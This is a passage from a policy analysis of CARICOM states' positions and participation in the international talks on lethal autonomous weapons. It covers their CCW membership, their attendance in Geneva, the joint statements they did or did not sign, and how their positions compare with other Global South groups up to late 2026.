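UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists the other nine as non-parties: the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Guyana, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Suriname.

Parties to the CCW have a say in its decisions and choose which of its protocols to accept. Each of the five Caribbean parties has accepted two of the original three. A future protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the parties that separately agreed to it.

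#### The workshop of July 2023

IMPACS used the two-day workshop in Port of Spain to try to increase these numbers. Jones said that since talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, only one of the four Caribbean states then party to the CCW had attended a CCW meeting on them, along with, apparently, one Caribbean observer state. He encouraged non-members to join the CCW and take a more active part in its meetings.

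Armour urged delegates to begin discussions with their own governments. His own country, Trinidad and Tobago, joined the CCW a year later and sponsored the General Assembly draft less than three months after that. None of the other nine non-members has joined, so the workshop had little success in increasing membership outside its host country.

#### Why so few delegations went to Geneva

Non-membership explains only a small part of CARICOM states' low participation in the talks. When the talks began, Jamaica had been a party to the convention for more than five years, and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for more than three. If Jones was right, three of the four Caribbean parties never used their seats. The remaining CARICOM states could have attended as observers, but almost none did.

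Cost is a better explanation, since the missed votes in New York suggest that some missions are short of staff, and CARICOM has repeatedly asked for help. In 2025 Kenrick Williams called for more funding for training programmes that would let small states take a meaningful part in carrying out disarmament commitments.

But cost does not explain why governments went to some meetings and not others. Wallace said that CARICOM members had played a leading role on the nuclear ban and had been active in the Arms Trade Treaty process from the start. They evidently found the people and money for the subjects that mattered most to them. Guns kill people in the Caribbean every day, while autonomous weapons are still a future threat there, so it would be reasonable for a small ministry to send its one disarmament expert to the arms trade talks.

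CARICOM governments most likely gave the Geneva talks a low priority because their budgets are small. A boycott is unlikely, since Wallace credited the CCW's work, Jamaica reaffirmed its support for the treaty in 2024, and Trinidad and Tobago joined it that year.

Jones's count ends in July 2023. Attendance may have improved since then, particularly after Trinidad and Tobago joined, but it is unclear how often Caribbean delegates have spoken in GGE sessions from 2023 to 2026.

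### The Geneva decisions of 2026

Two of the late changes that Human Rights Watch reported in the GGE's final report of 4 September 2026 bear directly on CARICOM's position.

Without the references to predictability, the text offers less support for the ban on "unpredictable" systems that CARICOM wanted in 2023. The narrowing to international humanitarian law also conflicted with the Declaration's concern with policing and border control. However, CARICOM's 2025 statement mentioned only humanitarian law in its passage on autonomous weapons, so it offered little support for a wider scope.

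The Review Conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 also fell short of what CARICOM had asked for, because the parties left open whether the instrument they would "elaborate" by 2028 would be legally binding.

It is unclear whether any CARICOM delegation spoke at either meeting. The five Caribbean parties had the right to take part in both decisions, and any of them could have blocked either one under the consensus rule. None appears to have done so, but this is not evidence of active support, because a consensus decision can also pass when a state is absent.

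The other nine CARICOM states can follow the talks up to 2028 only as observers unless they join the CCW. Membership takes effect six months after a state deposits its instrument of accession with the UN. A government that wanted full rights throughout 2028 would have to deposit its instrument by mid-2027.

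## How closely do CARICOM states agree with the rest of the Global South and with one another?

CARICOM states agree with most of the Global South that autonomous weapons need a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. In 2023 they also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which other groups have not clearly done. But they have largely stayed out of other governments' joint initiatives to press for negotiations, and none of the 14 states joined the statement that Brazil organised in Geneva in 2025. The members differ more in how active they are than in what they say they want.

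### The positions of other groups

In February 2023, six months before the Port of Spain conference, Costa Rica hosted the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. More than 30 states adopted its main document, the Belén Communiqué, according to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by two Human Rights Watch staff. The states agreed to work together towards the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, but did not specify which weapons to prohibit. They based their case on human rights law and the UN Charter as well as the law of war, so their concern, like CARICOM's, extended beyond armed conflict.

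The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) followed in April 2024 with a communiqué adopted in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Stop Killer Robots praised it, along with the Belén and Port of Spain declarations, as strong. The communiqué places West Africa among the supporters of new international law, but it is unclear whether it also supports a ban on weapons that target people. The later actions of individual West African governments are the best guide to which negotiating forum the region prefers. Sierra Leone and Nigeria both supported negotiations within the CCW.

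All 14 CARICOM states belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that Just Security puts at 125 states. In 2017 the movement said it hoped the CCW talks would lead to an instrument with prohibitions and regulations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots*.

Algeria spoke on 31 August 2026 for the African Group, which consists of the African states that have joined the CCW. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), the group wanted both prohibitions and restrictions, along with human judgement and control over a weapon's design, development and use. It asked the Review Conference in November to adopt a negotiating mandate.

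| Group | What to prohibit | Ban on weapons that target people | What to regulate | Where to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARICOM, 2023 | Unpredictable or uncontrollable systems | Yes | All other autonomous weapons | General Assembly and other inclusive forums |
| Belén, 2023 | Types not specified | Not specified | Types not specified | CCW or other multilateral forums |
| Freetown, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
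| Non-Aligned Movement, 2017 | Types not specified | Not specified | Types not specified | CCW |
| African Group, 2026 | Some systems, as in the GGE's text | Not specified | Other systems, without constraining lawful defence | CCW |

CARICOM's call for a ban on weapons that target people is unusual in this group but common among the treaty's supporters. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that most of them want to prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people. Sri Lanka asked the GGE in August 2026 for an "explicit unconditional ban" on weapons designed to target humans, and the Holy See made a similar request.

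The GGE's text, the one most likely to become a treaty, does not include the ban CARICOM wants. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a commentary by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, called the ban critical for protecting civilians but judged that states were unlikely to add it soon.

The African Group's position on regulation is more cautious than CARICOM's. Algeria said that the rules should not constrain the "lawful development, acquisition and use" of technologies that states need for legitimate security and defence. The part of CARICOM's Declaration that Stop Killer Robots quotes has no comparable reservation. Caribbean governments can more easily omit such a reservation because they have no arms industry to protect, whereas many African governments are fighting insurgencies and may want to remain free to use these technologies.

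Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a procedure under Article 8 of the CCW that could satisfy both sides of the disagreement over forum. One or more states propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General asks every High Contracting Party for its view. If a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, a negotiating conference open to all states follows. The nine CARICOM states outside the CCW could then negotiate without joining it first. The five Caribbean parties would each have a say in whether to hold the conference, and their votes could decide the outcome if the count were close.

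### Dissent within the Global South

Several governments in the Global South do not share the majority's view. India voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Nicaragua voted yes in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Iran abstained both times. Human Rights Watch lists 18 states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained. Eight of them belong to the Non-Aligned Movement: Belarus and North Korea, which voted no, and Fiji, India, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria, which abstained.

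Iran gave its reasons in the First Committee in November 2023, according to the UN General Assembly's meeting record. Its delegate objected to the draft's references to human rights and regional events, and to its lack of a clear definition of lethal autonomous weapons. He also argued that the GGE should concentrate on the CCW's members and not try to broaden its reach. Iran and CARICOM directly disagree on that point, since most CARICOM states are not CCW members and have asked for a more inclusive discussion.

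India's objections predate these votes. Human Rights Watch lists India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the military powers that have used the consensus rule to block treaty proposals. The list of abstentions does not include India's reasons. At the November 2023 meeting, its delegate explained India's abstention on a landmines resolution by citing the "legitimate defence requirements of States, especially those with long borders". India may reason the same way about autonomous weapons, but the delegate was not speaking about them. Long borders alone would not explain India's position, because Pakistan, which shares one of them, has joined the states calling for negotiations.

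India's change from voting no to abstaining is weak evidence that its policy has softened. The two resolutions called for different measures, and a government that abstains can still resist a treaty in Geneva.

Nicaragua's and Fiji's reasons are unclear, but Fiji's abstention shows that small island states do not automatically take the same position. Less than a year later, three of its Pacific neighbours, Kiribati, Nauru and Samoa, said they were ready to negotiate.

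### Which shared texts did CARICOM members endorse?

A government can support a treaty by signing a joint statement, which takes much less work than drafting its own. The table shows how many states, and how many of the 14 CARICOM members, joined each main text. The last two rows are running counts of governments' positions rather than texts they signed.

| Text or count | States | CARICOM members |
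|---|---|---|
| First Committee joint statement, October 2022 | 70 | Unclear |
| Belén Communiqué, February 2023 | More than 30 | At least 12, names unclear |
| Brazil's GGE statement, September 2025 | 42 | None |
| CCW working paper, November 2025 | 44 | None |
| Brazil's GGE statement, August–September 2026 | 41 when read out, later 47 | None of the 41 |
| States ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, September 2026 | 76 | None of the first 46 |
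| States supporting a treaty, September 2026 | 130 | Probably all 14 |

Governments that usually divide along group lines in the CCW joined the 2022 statement, and Article 36 credited them with overcoming some of those divisions.

If more than 30 of the 33 UN member states in Latin America and the Caribbean adopted the Belén communiqué, at most two did not, so at least 12 of the 14 CARICOM members must have adopted it. Just Security singles out Trinidad and Tobago, reporting that it, like Mexico, welcomed possible action in various venues, notably the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

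In Geneva, 39 High Contracting Parties and three observer states declared the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Ten other Latin American countries and the Dominican Republic joined Brazil, but no CARICOM state did. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025) presented the group's argument again at the CCW's annual meeting two months later. By then Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined and Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed, but the group still included no CARICOM state.

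Brazil read out an updated statement naming 41 states on 31 August 2026. The list later grew to 47, and it is unclear whether any of the six added states were Caribbean.

#### The 76 and the 130

Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 states that support a legally binding instrument in general (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). It separately counts 76 that are ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, some of which have not yet explicitly supported a binding instrument.

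Of the 76 states, 46 had declared their support by the end of 2025. All 46 had signed Brazil's statement or the working paper, and no CARICOM state signed either. Another 26 followed in March 2026, when the African Group declared its support, and four more in September. Some CARICOM states could be among these last 30, but not all 14. Only six of the 76 are not parties to the CCW, and one of those is Thailand, so at least four of CARICOM's nine non-parties are not among the 76.

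The 130 recorded supporters of the treaty probably include all 14 CARICOM states. Automated Decision Research accepts joint statements as evidence for the narrower count. If it does the same for the wider count, the Port of Spain Declaration and Jamaica's 2023 speech for CARICOM would qualify every member. The 14 would then make up more than a tenth of the recorded supporters, mostly because of texts they adopted together.

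### Differences of policy and of participation

Either of two policy differences could explain CARICOM's absence from Brazil's statements, if Caribbean governments took the Declaration seriously. The GGE's text lacks the ban on weapons that target people, and Brazil's group wanted to negotiate within the CCW, while CARICOM had asked for a more inclusive forum.

Other supporters of the ban saw no conflict between demanding it and accepting the text. Sri Lanka did both in the same speech, calling the text a basis for launching negotiations. Stop Killer Robots urged governments to accept the text as a starting point and add the ban later, and considered the choice of forum less important than starting. No CARICOM state appears to have announced an objection to Brazil's initiative, though a government taking a principled stand would normally do so.

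Low participation is the more likely explanation. States did not have to belong to the CCW to sign, since Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand signed in 2025 as observers, but a mission still has to follow the talks closely enough to hear of a joint statement and get its capital's approval in time. Automated Decision Research recorded 49 countries speaking at the GGE's March 2026 session, for themselves or for a group, and named the 26 that spoke five times or more. Those 26 include Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico and Panama, but no CARICOM state.

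The delegations that speak most often are less favourable to a treaty than governments in general, partly because small states, including CARICOM members, are absent from the debate. Of the 26 countries that speak most often, half support a binding instrument, eight do not and five have not declared a position. About two-thirds of all states support one.

A sponsorship programme funded by Australia, China, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Slovenia helped ten delegates travel to the August session. The chair hoped that they would consider joining the convention, so at least some probably came from non-member states. It is unclear whether any were Caribbean.

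The members also differ in how active they are in New York, where Trinidad and Tobago does the most. It sponsored the 2024 resolution, and Stop Killer Robots lists it and Barbados among the co-sponsors of the 2025 resolution. Both must have joined after mid-October, when the draft still had no CARICOM sponsor. Because Barbados co-sponsored the resolution, its apparent absence from the plenary vote that December is very unlikely to have expressed opposition.

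No CARICOM member took the harder step of proposing negotiations in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally did so in October 2026 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They wanted an expert group to negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago could have joined them because both are parties to the CCW.

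Policy differences among the 14 states are harder to find. Trinidad and Tobago was open to several forums in February 2023, while Jamaica, speaking for itself in 2024, asked only that states comply with international law. The two differed in emphasis, but neither contradicted the common position.

### Is a group declaration good evidence of each government's view?

Relying on group declarations is most justified for small states. A government with only a handful of diplomats cannot prepare a speech on every subject, so it speaks through its group, and the lack of a national statement does not mean that it has no view. It also had a chance to object before the group spoke. Counting only national statements would mostly measure the size of each state's foreign ministry.

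A government may accept a group text that it would never have proposed, because objecting would cause it more trouble than staying quiet. The Non-Aligned Movement's 2017 announcement is an example. Stop Killer Robots reported that most states were calling for a binding instrument by the end of that week's GGE meeting, but not at its start, and attributed the change largely to the movement. Only 22 countries supported a prohibition at the time. India, a member of the movement throughout, later voted against even requesting a report.

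Regional statements can also hide dissent. Burundi, a party to the CCW, voted against the General Assembly's resolution in December 2025. Three months later, the African Group expressed support for a binding instrument on behalf of its members, including Burundi. Nicaragua probably adopted the Belén Communiqué, since nearly every country in the region did, but it abstained in the General Assembly the following year.

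India, Burundi and Nicaragua all broke publicly with their groups, but no CARICOM state has contradicted the group's Declaration in a plenary vote. Because CARICOM is also small, it is reasonable to count all 14 states as supporters of a treaty in principle.

There is much less evidence on the ban on weapons that target people. For most of the 14 governments, the only known endorsement is the Declaration their delegates adopted in Port of Spain. CARICOM's later calls for a treaty left the ban out, and none of the General Assembly's resolutions put it to a vote.
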